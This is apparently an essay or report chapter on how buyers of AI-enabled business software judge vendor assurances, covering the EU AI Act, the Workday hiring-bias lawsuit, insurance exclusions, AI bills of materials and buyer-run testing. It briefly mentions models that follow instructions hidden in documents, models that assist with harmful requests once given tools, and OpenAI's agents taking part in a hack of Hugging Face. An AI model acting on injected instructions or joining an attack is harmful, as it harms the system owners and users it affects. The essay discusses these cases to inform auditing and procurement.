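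This supports trusting the vendor, but Article 25 can also move the provider's duties to the buyer. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it rebrands one, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. An employer that buys a general writing assistant and uses it to rank job applicants could become the provider without changing the software. If a company only puts its own name on a high-risk system, the parties may allocate the duties differently by contract, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 25*.

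Most of the duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the date for uses such as recruitment and credit assessment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to a second article in National Law Review. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, the date is 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated by its research service in October 2026, lists one published harmonised standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management at AI providers. The others are still in development. A buyer choosing recruitment software in December 2026 therefore cannot assume that the vendor has had to show that the software meets these rules.

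Bank supervisors leave less room for relying on a supplier. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, keeps a bank fully responsible for its legal obligations when it contracts out technology services. In June 2023, the three US federal banking agencies issued guidance that using a third party does not reduce a bank's responsibility to operate soundly and obey the law. A bank whose loan software unlawfully rejects applicants can seek compensation from the vendor, but it cannot excuse itself to its supervisor by blaming the vendor.

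### *Mobley v. Workday*

An American lawsuit is testing whether a vendor is also liable to people who never bought its product. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which makes personnel software, in 2023, alleging that its applicant-screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court refused to treat Workday as an employment agency but accepted that it could be its customers' *agent*, because employers had plausibly delegated to it their traditional work of rejecting and advancing candidates. According to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the court partly wanted to avoid a loophole in liability, and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported the agent theory.

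In May 2025 the court let the age claim proceed as a *collective action*, a group lawsuit that people must choose to join. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) believes this was the first such decision in the country about AI in hiring. The proposed group covered people aged 40 and over who had applied for jobs through Workday's platform since September 2020 and were denied employment recommendations (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). But Mobley had to clear only a "low bar", according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). The decision allowed lawyers to notify possible members and did not decide whether the software discriminated.

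The judge widened Workday's legal exposure on 22 June 2026. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that California's anti-discrimination law can apply even to applicants outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters there. The judge also let stand a claim that the software screens out disabled people through proxies such as gaps in employment. Workday called the claims false and said it rigorously tests its products to confirm they do not harm protected groups.

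In the latest filings, dated 10 November, Workday opposed the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes and asked the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). Workday argues that for the overwhelming majority of them there is no evidence that its AI features scored or screened them. It also says applicants reported the same rejection or silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. Nobody has yet proved or disproved discrimination, and the judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

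None of these arguments depends on a foundation model from another company, but they are relevant to products that contain one. If the agency theory survives, a vendor can owe money to outsiders who never agreed to its liability cap. Workday, however, says in the filings that Bot Mutiny summarises that it only supplies software and made none of the hiring decisions at issue. It adds that two different companies built the disputed features, which each customer switches on and configures. Workday is therefore arguing that employers made the decisions, including any employer that bought the software because it expected Workday to stand behind it.

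The employers may also be drawn into the case. The law firm Smith, Gambrell & Russell notes in *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire* that the court ordered Workday to produce its customer list. The firm warns of joint liability, disputes over indemnities and claims against the employers.

### Insurers exclude AI

A vendor's promise to pay is worth only as much as the vendor can pay, and a small vendor may depend on its insurer. Until recently, general business insurance policies did not mention AI, so they covered AI losses by default. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, calls this "silent AI" and compares it with the situation about twenty years ago, when ordinary policies covered hacking losses that insurers had not priced.

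In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms for most US general liability policies, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. According to Jergler's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. The second removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to the part of a policy that covers a company's products and finished work.

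*ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Berkshire Hathaway and W.R. Berkley had all filed to use these forms or their own equivalents by April. It cites 2,369 exclusion records in 49 states by mid-year. Those records are regulatory filings, so despite the headline they do not show how many policies contain an exclusion. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) adds that no admitted product (one from a state-licensed insurer) replaced the lost cover.

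General liability insurance would probably not have paid for the distributor's unsold insulation anyway, because nobody was hurt and nothing was damaged. For a loss like that, a software vendor needs errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers financial harm from professional mistakes. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions are spreading to those policies too. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) found in September that most insurers' wording still did not mention AI, which leaves claims open to dispute. A buyer who relies on a small vendor's indemnity should therefore read the vendor's policy as well as its contract.

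Lyons explains that insurers are nervous because one error can cause thousands of identical claims, as when a badly calibrated vision system on a production line passes a whole defective run, and because they have little loss history from which to set a price. A model in business software can also repeat one error across many customers. If the distributor's vendor has 50 customers on the same terms and one model release makes the same mistake for all of them, the vendor owes up to $10 million, its entire annual income from those contracts. The exclusions show that some insurers would rather not take on this risk, even when the insured company is reputable, but they are not evidence that models behave badly.

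### When liability gives the vendor a reason to test

A vendor can promise to pay without testing the model, and a start-up with no assets can do so without putting money at risk, so the promise alone is not evidence that the model behaves well. Defenders can reply that a vendor with money at risk has a reason to test the model and reject a bad one, so the buyer can infer something from the risk the vendor accepts, and more when the sum at risk is larger.

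Suppose a $300,000 yearly testing programme would cut each customer's chance of a $5 million loss from 2% to 0.5%. The vendor has 50 customers, each paying $200,000 a year. If a customer leaves after a serious error, the vendor also loses five years of fees, or $1 million. The vendor's expected saving is 1.5% of what one such error costs it, multiplied by 50:

| What one error costs the vendor | Expected yearly saving from testing | More than the $300,000 cost? |
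|---|---|---|
| $200,000, the cap | $150,000 | No |
| $1.2 million, the cap plus lost fees | $900,000 | Yes |
| $5 million, the full loss | $3.75 million | Yes |

With these numbers, testing would cost the vendor more than it saved if capped liability were its only concern, even though its customers would together avoid $3.75 million in expected losses. The vendor's fear of losing customers makes testing worthwhile. Larger vendors also have more reason to test, because one round of tests serves every customer. A vendor with more than 100 such customers would gain from testing even if capped liability were its only concern.

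Reputation gives a vendor reason to prevent errors only if customers notice them and trace them to the product. The distributor will notice the error when the insulation arrives. An employer whose software rejects a good applicant will probably never learn of the mistake, so the vendor loses no business over it. For hiring software, the main financial reason to test may be the threat of a lawsuit from the applicant, which depends partly on whether the theory in *Mobley* survives. Vendors also have less reason to worry about losing customers who would need a year to move their records elsewhere.

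A buyer can therefore judge a vendor's confidence partly by the terms it accepts. A well-funded vendor that agrees to cover up to $5 million in losses from inaccurate summaries probably has some confidence in them, although it may simply have priced the expected losses into its fees. A vendor that disclaims all errors from the model gives no such sign, however famous it is. In either case, the buyer can ask for the test results, which a vendor that tested because it had so much to lose should have. Those results would be better evidence of the summaries' accuracy than the vendor's willingness to pay for errors.

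## The case for listing the model as a component

A buyer who wants to ask for test results must first know that the product contains a model, and preferably which one. Supporters of disclosure argue that a buyer cannot manage a dependency it does not know it has, so vendors should list the model among a product's components, much as food makers list ingredients. In CyberScoop's *Major world economies spell out key elements of AI 'ingredients list'*, Daniel Bardenstein, chief executive of Manifest Cyber, gives the example of a hospital buying a medical device with AI in it and says that "the first step to trust is to identify what is this AI". Bardenstein has built a tool that generates such component lists.

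Listing the model as a component lets customers respond faster when someone finds a flaw in it. Suppose a company uses 40 products with AI features and learns that one release of a model follows instructions hidden in documents. Without lists, the company has to write to 40 vendors and wait for replies. With machine-readable lists, it can search for the release, find the six products that contain it and switch off their AI features the same day. If the lists are complete, it can also leave the other 34 products alone.

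A list should also make assurance laundering less likely, because a buyer who sees another company's name beside the model has a reason to ask whether the vendor's SOC 2 report covers that company.

### From software parts to models

The first US baseline for lists of software components followed a presidential order on cybersecurity in May 2021. The US Department of Commerce's *The Minimum Elements For a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2021) set out seven data fields: the supplier, the component's name, its version, any other unique identifiers, its relationship to the software that contains it, the author of the list, and the date and time the list was compiled. The main purpose was to let organisations check components against databases of known security flaws.

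The department asked much less of cloud providers. Because cloud software changes often and customers neither run nor repair it, the department recommended that providers simply assert that they keep an SBOM internally. Many AI features in business software run in the cloud, so under that advice their buyers would have been told that an SBOM existed without receiving it.

In June 2025, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extended the idea to AI. Government experts then worked out the details, and on 12 May 2026 the group published its minimum elements for an "SBOM for AI", which others call an AIBOM. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, one of the publishers, lists faster response to vulnerabilities and security breaches as a benefit in *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026),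 so the list, like a SOC 2 report, is mainly a security document.

In July 2026 the US cybersecurity agency (CISA) and 17 partner bodies replaced the 2021 baseline with *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). The new baseline adds the component's licence, a *hash* (a digital fingerprint of a file) and the list author's digital signature. It applies to cloud and AI software but has no fields specific to AI. A list can include AI systems as components, but its author may leave out files that are not code. A model's weights are numbers rather than code, so a vendor could argue that the general baseline does not require it to list them.

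### The seven G7 clusters

The G7 list groups its elements into seven clusters:

| Cluster | Elements | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who wrote the list, when, with which tool and in which format |
| System | 9 | The product as a whole: its components, version and purpose, and where its data goes |
| Models | 13 | Each model's name, producer, version, properties, training and licence |
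| Datasets | 10 | The data used during the model's life: its origin, content, sensitivity and licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware needed to run the system |
| Security | 4 | Protective controls, certifications, security policy and known vulnerabilities |
| Performance indicators | 2 | Security test results, and operating figures such as uptime and response time |

Despite its name, the last cluster has no element for how often the system's answers are wrong. A vendor could fill in both of its elements for an expense assistant without counting the assistant's false duplicates. The model description in the third cluster comes closer, since it should include known weaknesses and limitations, but the G7 group prescribes no tests for finding them.

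The security cluster could even encourage assurance laundering. One of its elements lists the cybersecurity standards and certifications the producer obtained for the model or system. A buyer who sees "ISO 27001" in the same file as the model's name might assume the certificate covers the model's answers.

In *Utilizing SBOM for Transparent AI Risk Communication*, Helmer, Fink and Poretschkin (2025) address more than security. They want every company in an AI value chain to tell the others about possible sources of risk and how to reduce them, and they find both potential and gaps in using an SBOM for this.

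### Producer, version, lineage, hash and licence

Five pieces of information matter most to a buyer who wants to know whose model is inside. The first is the **producer**. The G7 field can name several companies, including those that originally trained the model and those that later fine-tuned it. If a payroll vendor fine-tunes an open-weight model, for example, the entry can name both the original developer and the vendor. CISA's general baseline allows only one producer per component.

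The producer field does not identify who runs the model. GPT-5.6 in Copilot would have OpenAI as its producer whether it ran on Microsoft's servers or OpenAI's. The difference would have to appear in the system cluster, which describes how data flows between components and external services.

A pinned version identifies a particular release of the model that the buyer can search for. If the entry gives only a general name, the model may change while the entry stays the same. CISA expects a new list with each software version or update, but a vendor can issue one only if it knows that something has changed.

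**Lineage** records which earlier model a model came from, for example through fine-tuning or *distillation* (training one model to imitate another's outputs). The G7 group includes it in the model description instead of giving it a separate field. Lineage matters because faults can pass from one model to the next. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's technical report on Claude 4, which describes how the company accidentally trained an early version on invented material generated by Claude 3. That version then repeated the material.

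A single lineage entry shows little of this ancestry. Hong and colleagues traced 15 model families by hand and recorded 2,778 dependencies, some of them nine steps from the finished model. The developers of OLMo 3, an open model, avoided using Meta's Llama models directly because of Llama's licence. But one dataset they used drew on a second dataset, whose prompts Llama 3.1 had rewritten. According to Hong and colleagues, AIBOMs track only direct dependencies, so an AIBOM for OLMo 3 could list the first dataset correctly without mentioning Llama.

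A **hash** is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Changing even one of a model's weights produces a different hash. If a vendor downloads an open-weight model and its hash matches the one the developer published, the vendor can be confident that it has the same file. Fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the hash, so a fine-tuned model's hash cannot be used to identify the original model. A matching hash also does not indicate the model's quality.

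The **licence** sets out how the vendor may use the model. The G7 field can also record whether the weights, architecture, training data or training method are open. For a rented model, the entry would usually point to the provider's commercial terms.

### A sample list for the expense assistant

Suppose the vendor of the expense assistant that flagged Marta's second taxi is called Tallyhouse. It rents a model, Corvus 3, from a provider called Halden AI, which runs the model on its own servers. All these names are invented. A shortened AIBOM might contain the following entries:

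| Field | Entry | Who knows the answer | Can the buyer check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| List author | Tallyhouse, 1 December 2026 | Tallyhouse | Yes, from the digital signature |
| System and version | Expense Assistant 4.2 | Tallyhouse | Partly, from the version shown in the product |
| Data flow | Receipt to Tallyhouse, then to Halden's servers and back | Tallyhouse | Partly, from the contract and list of subprocessors |
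| Retrieved data | The buyer's own expense rules | Tallyhouse and the buyer | Yes |
| Model producer | Halden AI | Tallyhouse | Partly, from the list of subprocessors |
| Model version | Corvus 3, release of 14 August 2026 | Tallyhouse knows what it requests; Halden knows what it runs | No |
| Model licence | Halden's commercial terms; weights closed | Tallyhouse and Halden | Partly, if Halden publishes its terms |
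| Model lineage | Unknown | Halden | No |
| Training data | Unknown | Halden | No |
| Model hash | Unknown | Halden | No |
| Uptime | 99.9% | Tallyhouse | Yes, by monitoring the service |

Tallyhouse can fill in most of the entries about its own product. It can name the model and the release it requests, but it has to take Halden's word that this is the release Halden runs. Only Halden can supply the hash, because only Halden has the weights. The G7 group anticipates this and tells authors who lack the file to enter "unknown". Even if Halden gave Tallyhouse a hash, the buyer would have no file to compare it with.

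CISA requires authors to distinguish information they do not know from information they are withholding. The rule works well for the vendor's own secrets. If Tallyhouse knew the model's name but refused to list it, the buyer would see "withheld" and could treat the list as incomplete. But when Halden refuses to tell Tallyhouse what data it trained the model on, Tallyhouse truthfully writes "unknown". The buyer then cannot tell whether Halden is keeping a secret or has lost track of its own data.

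If Tallyhouse had downloaded an open-weight model, its list could include a hash that Tallyhouse had computed itself and compared with the developer's published one. The buyer would still have to trust Tallyhouse's report of that comparison, unless the product ran on the buyer's own computers and included the model file.

Research on automatic AIBOMs often assumes that whoever produces the AIBOM has the model file. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes software that records a model and its dependencies as the model runs. The software was tested in a simulated secure research environment on a model that predicts cancer outcomes, and the paper reports 98.7% "reproducibility fidelity" and a 63% reduction in manual oversight. The AIBOM's model field is a hash of the model file, so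 a hospital that runs its own model could fill it in, but Tallyhouse could not because it doesn't have the file.

### CycloneDX, SPDX and signed records

The G7 group decided what to record but didn't choose a format. CISA names two widely used formats, SPDX and CycloneDX. The Linux Foundation hosts SPDX, and CycloneDX comes from the OWASP Foundation, a software security non-profit. People and programs can read both formats, and both have extensions for AI. CISA advises organisations to accept any widely used, interoperable format, so a buyer has little reason to insist on one.

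The formats differ more in how they describe AI components. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) reports that SPDX treats a dataset as an ordinary file or package, with a licence and checksum but no field for its role, such as training or testing. CycloneDX has a component type for data and a more detailed way to record vulnerabilities, but it does not link datasets to one another or connect a model's weights to the code that produced them. Safronov and colleagues were arguing for their own alternative, and both formats are still developing.

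*AIBoMGen* (2026), which surveys related projects before presenting its own generator, found that most do not produce standard SPDX or CycloneDX files. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) describes one that does, the OWASP generator, which creates CycloneDX lists for models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The generator would not help Tallyhouse with a model that Halden never published.

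Safronov and colleagues' alternative, the Trusted AI Bill of Materials (TAIBOM), adds signatures at each stage of a model's development. The developer computes and signs a hash of each training dataset and of the training code. After training, the developer signs the weights and links them to the signed data, code and settings. The software that runs the finished model gets its own signed record. Anyone with access to the files can recompute the hashes to check whether anything has changed.

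Suppose an attacker adds 500 fake receipts to a training dataset after the developer has signed it. The dataset's hash no longer matches, so a check exposes the change. If the fake receipts were already there when the developer signed, the check finds nothing. Safronov and colleagues acknowledge that "trusted" does not mean "secure" in their system, which depends on honest data suppliers and reliable signing authorities. They have also not yet worked out how to withdraw a signature when someone later finds a bad component.

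A signature on the list itself, which CISA now includes in its baseline, shows only who issued the list and that nobody has altered it since. If Tallyhouse enters the wrong model and signs the list, the buyer will still find the signature valid.

For a rented model, the provider would have to sign the weights and give outsiders a way to confirm that its servers use them. One way might be hardware that can report to them which software it is running. *AIBoMGen* mentions a project called Atlas that uses such a feature in Intel's processors to record a model's history. Tallyhouse's customers could benefit only if Halden agreed to take part.

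### Friedman and Leiserson's smaller core

Some supporters of disclosure have objections to the G7 list. Allan Friedman led much of the US government's work on SBOMs before joining the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. In a June 2026 memo on what AIBOMs still lack, *Driving AI Transparency*, Friedman and his colleague Leiserson (2026) call the G7 document a valuable contribution but object to the label "minimum elements". They count 48 fields (the document's own lists add up to 50), and the G7 group states that none is mandatory, so a buyer cannot use the list as a minimum standard.

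The 2021 baseline was not a legal requirement either, but it set out what the department considered necessary for an SBOM to serve its purpose, so a buyer could reject a list without version numbers as inadequate. By contrast, a vendor that omits the model's producer from a G7 list can tell the buyer that the field was only a suggestion.

Some fields are also too open-ended for programs to compare. Under "security controls", one vendor might write "encryption" and another might attach thirty pages. Friedman and Leiserson give this field and "model input-output properties" as examples, and warn that some fields may need considerable standardisation before different organisations fill them in consistently.

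They also complain that the G7 experts drew up the list without broad public participation. The 2021 baseline drew on an open process that the US government had begun in 2018 with software makers, customers and security researchers. Friedman helped lead that earlier work, so he has a stake in the comparison. Dmitry Raidman, co-founder of the software security company Cybeats, is more satisfied. He told CyberScoop that the G7 guidance covers 80 to 90% of what is needed and provides a clear baseline where none existed. Like Bardenstein, he has built an AIBOM generator. Bardenstein questioned how easily organisations could put the guidance into practice.

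Friedman and Leiserson propose a smaller starting set of fields. Their sample legislation lists 21 for officials to consider, 12 for datasets and nine for models. The model fields are name, identifiers, version, supplier, origin, lineage, licence, a hash or equivalent, and supporting documents such as evaluation reports. The vendor would provide them with a full SBOM for the ordinary software. Separating the supplier from the origin solves a problem with the G7 producer field. If Tallyhouse rented Corvus 3 through a cloud company instead of directly from Halden, the cloud company would be the supplier and Halden the origin.

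Friedman and Leiserson concede that even in this shorter set, four of the dataset fields, including country of origin and processing history, need more work before anyone can standardise them. They also expect the largest commercial providers to keep treating training data and lineage as trade secrets. They would keep those fields anyway and have vendors record each gap as a "known unknown". A buyer comparing two expense assistants could then see that one vendor knows where its model came from and the other does not. Friedman and Leiserson hope that visible gaps and customer pressure will together gradually make secrecy less normal.

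According to "Assurance Laundering", buyers don't need to wait for an agreed format, because a contract can already require a vendor to know what its product contains. The paper's sample contract clause makes the vendor keep an inventory of software, models, datasets, retrieval resources, tools and services, detailed enough to work out quickly whether a newly discovered flaw affects the product. If a fault is found in Corvus 3, for example, Tallyhouse has to be able to tell the firm whether it uses that release. The payment card industry's security standard already requires a similar inventory of software components.

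This arrangement is weak because the buyer never sees the inventory and has to take the vendor's word that it exists and is adequate. Friedman and Leiserson admit this and look to contract law, laws against false claims and outside certification to keep vendors honest. The buyer still has to trust the vendor, but on a specific claim that a court could find false. Friedman and Leiserson also want the internal inventory to be a step towards lists that customers receive. Their sample legislation gives officials 540 days to settle the minimum fields and another 180 to start changing procurement rules to require an AIBOM.

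A shared list could also strengthen the buyer's contract. Friedman and Leiserson note that a difference between the list and the product can itself be a breach. If Tallyhouse promised Corvus 3 and quietly substituted a cheaper model, the firm could claim a breach without first proving that the cheaper model caused an error. Few AI vendors now warrant that their products match their documentation, so this would help buyers who could detect the switch.

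### Components and behaviour

Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge that the AIBOM they propose can show what a system is built from but cannot fully capture how it behaves at a particular moment. Modern AI systems retrieve documents, call outside tools and respond to what users type, and some create temporary agents that disappear when a task is finished. If Marta's firm uploads new expense rules, the assistant may judge the next day's receipts differently even though the vendor's list of models and software has not changed. Raidman likewise told CyberScoop that the G7 guidance does not adequately deal with AI systems while they are running.

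The G7 group considered adding an element for how much a system can decide on its own, but left it out, partly because countries may address autonomy in other ways. It also warns that a list is not enough even for security unless organisations connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners. Those tools might alert Marta's firm to a security flaw in the software around Corvus 3, but they would be unlikely to detect that the assistant confuses a morning taxi with an evening one of the same price.

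A correct list would at least show Marta's employer whose model drafted the note about her taxi, and it might link to Halden's own evaluation of Corvus 3. But Halden would have tested its model without Tallyhouse's instructions or the firm's expense rules. If the firm took a complete, properly signed list as evidence that the assistant handles receipts accurately, it would be laundering assurance from the list itself.

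## The case for testing the product in use

Some researchers and buyers would settle the question of Marta's taxi by giving the assistant a batch of receipts and counting its mistakes. They doubt that anyone can predict what a product will do from a certificate or a component list, because the same model behaves differently with different instructions, documents, tools and users.

Suppose Tallyhouse and a competitor both rent Corvus 3. Tallyhouse's instructions tell the model to flag any two receipts for the same amount on the same day, while the competitor's also require the times to match. Tallyhouse's product flags Marta's evening taxi and the competitor's accepts it, although both vendors could truthfully list the same model. The competitor's product may also flag the taxi if the buyer supplies expense rules that allow only one a day. Linking the product to the taxi company's booking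 records might clear her. A manager who asks whether Marta is claiming twice may get a different answer from one who asks for a summary.

Component lists provide little information about any of this. Sheh and Geappen (2025), in *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management*, compare a *model card*, a developer's description of a model's performance and intended uses, to a nutrition label rather than an ingredients list. Even a good model card describes only one component of a product. Sheh and Geappen argue that a buyer of ordinary software may be able to add up the risks from each supplier, but that in an AI system those risks can interact in ways that are hard to predict.

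### How small effects add up

Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, call this build-up of effects a *cascade*. In their example, an employee types "I'm feeling overwhelmed" into a company's mental health chatbot. A database retrieves the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and a bought-in AI service classifies the case as a crisis. A language model then writes a reply to fit the crisis plan. The company ends up with a formal report about a moment of stress, even though each component may have done roughly what its maker intended.

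The example is hypothetical, and the paper reports no experiment of its own. It argues that audits of foundation models usually test the model alone or change one component at a time, so they can miss behaviour that appears only when the components work together.

Neumann and Singh also criticise tests of the finished product. Such a test may show that something went wrong but not why, and it can miss problems nobody thought to look for. They want auditors to trace how data changes as it passes between components. A buyer deciding whether to sign a contract does not need this tracing, since it can reject an assistant that accuses honest employees whatever the cause. The vendor needs to know the cause to repair the product.

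### Testing the expense assistant

A buyer has one advantage over an outside evaluator, which is that it knows what it will use the product for. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes predicting how people will use an AI system as one of the main difficulties in assessing it. Marta's employer already has thousands of old receipts. It could test the assistant as follows:

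1. The firm collects several hundred past receipts in roughly the proportions in which staff submit them, and removes names and card numbers. Someone who knows the expense rules records the right answer for each. The firm can add awkward cases, such as two taxis at the same price, but it should count them separately because they would exaggerate the everyday error rate.
2. Before seeing any results, the firm defines a serious error. Here it is a note that wrongly suggests an employee claimed twice. The test also needs some real duplicates, because an assistant that never flagged anything would accuse nobody and be useless.
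3. The firm runs the receipts through the finished product before it buys, with its own expense rules loaded. A vendor's demonstration account may use different rules.
4. The firm keeps the right answers to itself and holds some receipts back for later. The vendor's servers receive every receipt in the test, and a vendor that also had the answers could tune the product to those receipts without improving it on others.
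5. The firm repeats the test after each change it learns of, including changes to its own rules, because an update can make the old results stale.
6. Once the assistant is in use, someone checks a random sample of its work each month. The sample has to include receipts the assistant accepted, because nobody complains about a duplicate that gets paid.

Researchers have tested commercial legal research tools from the outside in a similar way.

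### How many receipts are enough

Suppose the firm tests the assistant on 300 receipts for genuine, separate expenses and it makes no false accusations. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. The firm can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of trials gives almost the same limit. A single error would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

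A limit of 1% may not be low enough. If staff submit 1,000 receipts a month, the firm could expect up to ten false accusations. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and typical of the firm's expenses, so 300 receipts from one taxi company, all in the same layout, would reveal little about hotel bills.

Detecting a change takes more receipts. Suppose the firm counts every wrong decision, serious or not, and an update raises the rate from 5% to 8%. The firm wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise (the test's *power*) and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed. With p₁ and p₂ as the two error rates, the number of receipts needed in each round is approximately:

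n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

For a rise from 5% to 8%, this gives about 1,055 receipts before the update and 1,055 after it. With only 300 each time, the rate would have to reach about 11% for the test to have the same chance of detecting the rise.

The firm can do better by running the same receipts through both versions and comparing the answers one by one. If the update spoils 4% of the answers and corrects 1%, the overall rate still rises from 5% to 8%, but about 430 receipts are enough to detect it. The table assumes that a person takes two minutes to check each answer:

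| What the firm wants to find out | Receipts | Checking time |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the error rate is below 1%, if no errors appear | 300 | 10 hours |
| Whether the error rate is below 0.1%, if no errors appear | 3,000 | 100 hours |
| Whether an update raised the rate from 5% to 8%, using new receipts each time | 1,055 before and 1,055 after | 70 hours |
| The same rise, using the same receipts twice | 430 | 29 hours |

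A program can check yes-or-no answers, such as whether two receipts are duplicates, once someone has recorded the correct answers. A person has to check a contract summary, which may take much longer than two minutes.

### What gets in the buyer's way

The obvious obstacle to this testing is the time it takes. A bank choosing software for 5,000 employees can easily spend ten hours checking it, but a dentist's practice with 40 AI features across its programs could not spend ten hours on each.

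The licence may also restrict testing. Some licences forbid customers to publish benchmark results, or even to run benchmarks, without the vendor's consent. Lawyers call these restrictions DeWitt clauses, after a computer scientist whose comparison of databases in the 1980s displeased Oracle. Large buyers can negotiate a right to test, but small ones usually have to accept the standard terms.

A buyer usually can't test the model separately either. If Tallyhouse's assistant fails, the firm could rent Corvus 3 directly from Halden and try the same receipts, but without Tallyhouse's instructions it would be testing a different system. So the firm would have to take the vendor's word for the cause of the failure and for the repair.

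Rare failures are the hardest to detect. If an assistant makes a disastrous error once in 2,000 receipts, a test of 300 has only a 14% chance of catching it. The firm would need about 6,000 receipts for a 95% chance. Twenty customers that each tested 300 receipts could reach that number together, unless their licences forbade them to share the results.

### Audits of the model provider

A buyer that can't afford its own test may look for someone who has already done one. One possibility is an audit of the company that made the model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that outside experts examine the developers of the most capable models, using confidential information, to verify the developers' safety claims and compare their practices with relevant standards. They define four levels of assurance:

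- **Limited.** Auditors spend a few weeks to a few months on one system, with access to several versions of the model and a small amount of internal information.
- **Moderate.** Over several months, auditors also interview staff, read internal safety documents and repeat some of the company's own tests.
- **High.** A lead auditor stays for years, can inspect the inner workings of every model, and may investigate any area of concern.
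- **Very high.** Auditors check continuously and thoroughly enough to detect deliberate deception by the company.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that only the limited level was achievable immediately and that the two highest levels were not yet feasible. They recommended the limited level as a baseline for frontier developers generally and the moderate level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

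These audits would look for large harms: deliberate misuse, dangerous unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. Brundage and colleagues compared this scope with 300 recent incidents and found that it left out some that did little damage, such as invented citations in a book about machine learning. A false note about a taxi would probably fall outside the scope too.

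Even a thorough audit of Halden would not fully apply to Tallyhouse's product. Brundage and colleagues exclude companies that only build on someone else's model. They also warn of "configuration drift", in which a change to an instruction, filter or document source makes an audit's conclusions out of date even though the model is the same. An audit of the model can make the product look safer or more dangerous than it is. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may assist with them once a vendor connects it to tools, while good controls around a worrying model may keep a product safe.

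Brundage and colleagues nevertheless think that an audit of a vendor is fully credible only if someone has audited the model too. That is a reasonable standard for risks such as sabotage, which a vendor is unlikely to detect from outside. It seems too strict for detecting duplicate receipts, where the error rate on the firm's own receipts is good evidence even if no one has audited Halden.

The developer usually pays for such work. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that claims about AI safety still depend entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they choose. It proposes a central body to accredit assessors, fund them and protect their independence. Brundage and colleagues point to Enron as a warning about auditors who depend on a few large clients, and call for other ways to pay for audits.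 The problem remains even when the evaluator is a non-profit. According to Stan's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), after OpenAI's agents took part in a hack of Hugging Face, METR investigated the incident with credits that OpenAI paid for. The investigation used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units in which providers charge for their models.

### AIUC-1 and the finished product

AIUC-1, the standard that the AICPA now offers alongside SOC 2 examinations, comes closer to what a buyer needs because it applies to the vendor's product. It covers AI *agents*, which can answer questions and also take actions with software tools. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched it in 2025.

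According to Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC authorised, AIUC begins by helping the vendor fix any gaps. It then tests the system in production for hallucinations, hidden instructions, data leaks, unsafe use of tools and harmful outputs. An independent auditor then reviews the evidence. Sensiba, another audit firm that offers the certification, describes a review of production code, settings and logs, and testing with thousands of hostile prompts. AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter.

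An AIUC-1 certificate is far more relevant to a product's behaviour than a SOC 2 report, but the vendor still decides much of what it covers. Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor chooses which agent to certify and with which tools and data. The vendor also chooses its auditor. Documents alone can satisfy a requirement in parts of the standard that depend on judgement, including safety. An expense assistant could resist every hostile prompt and still mistake an evening taxi for a morning one. The tests could miss this error because they would not normally include the firm's receipts or rules.

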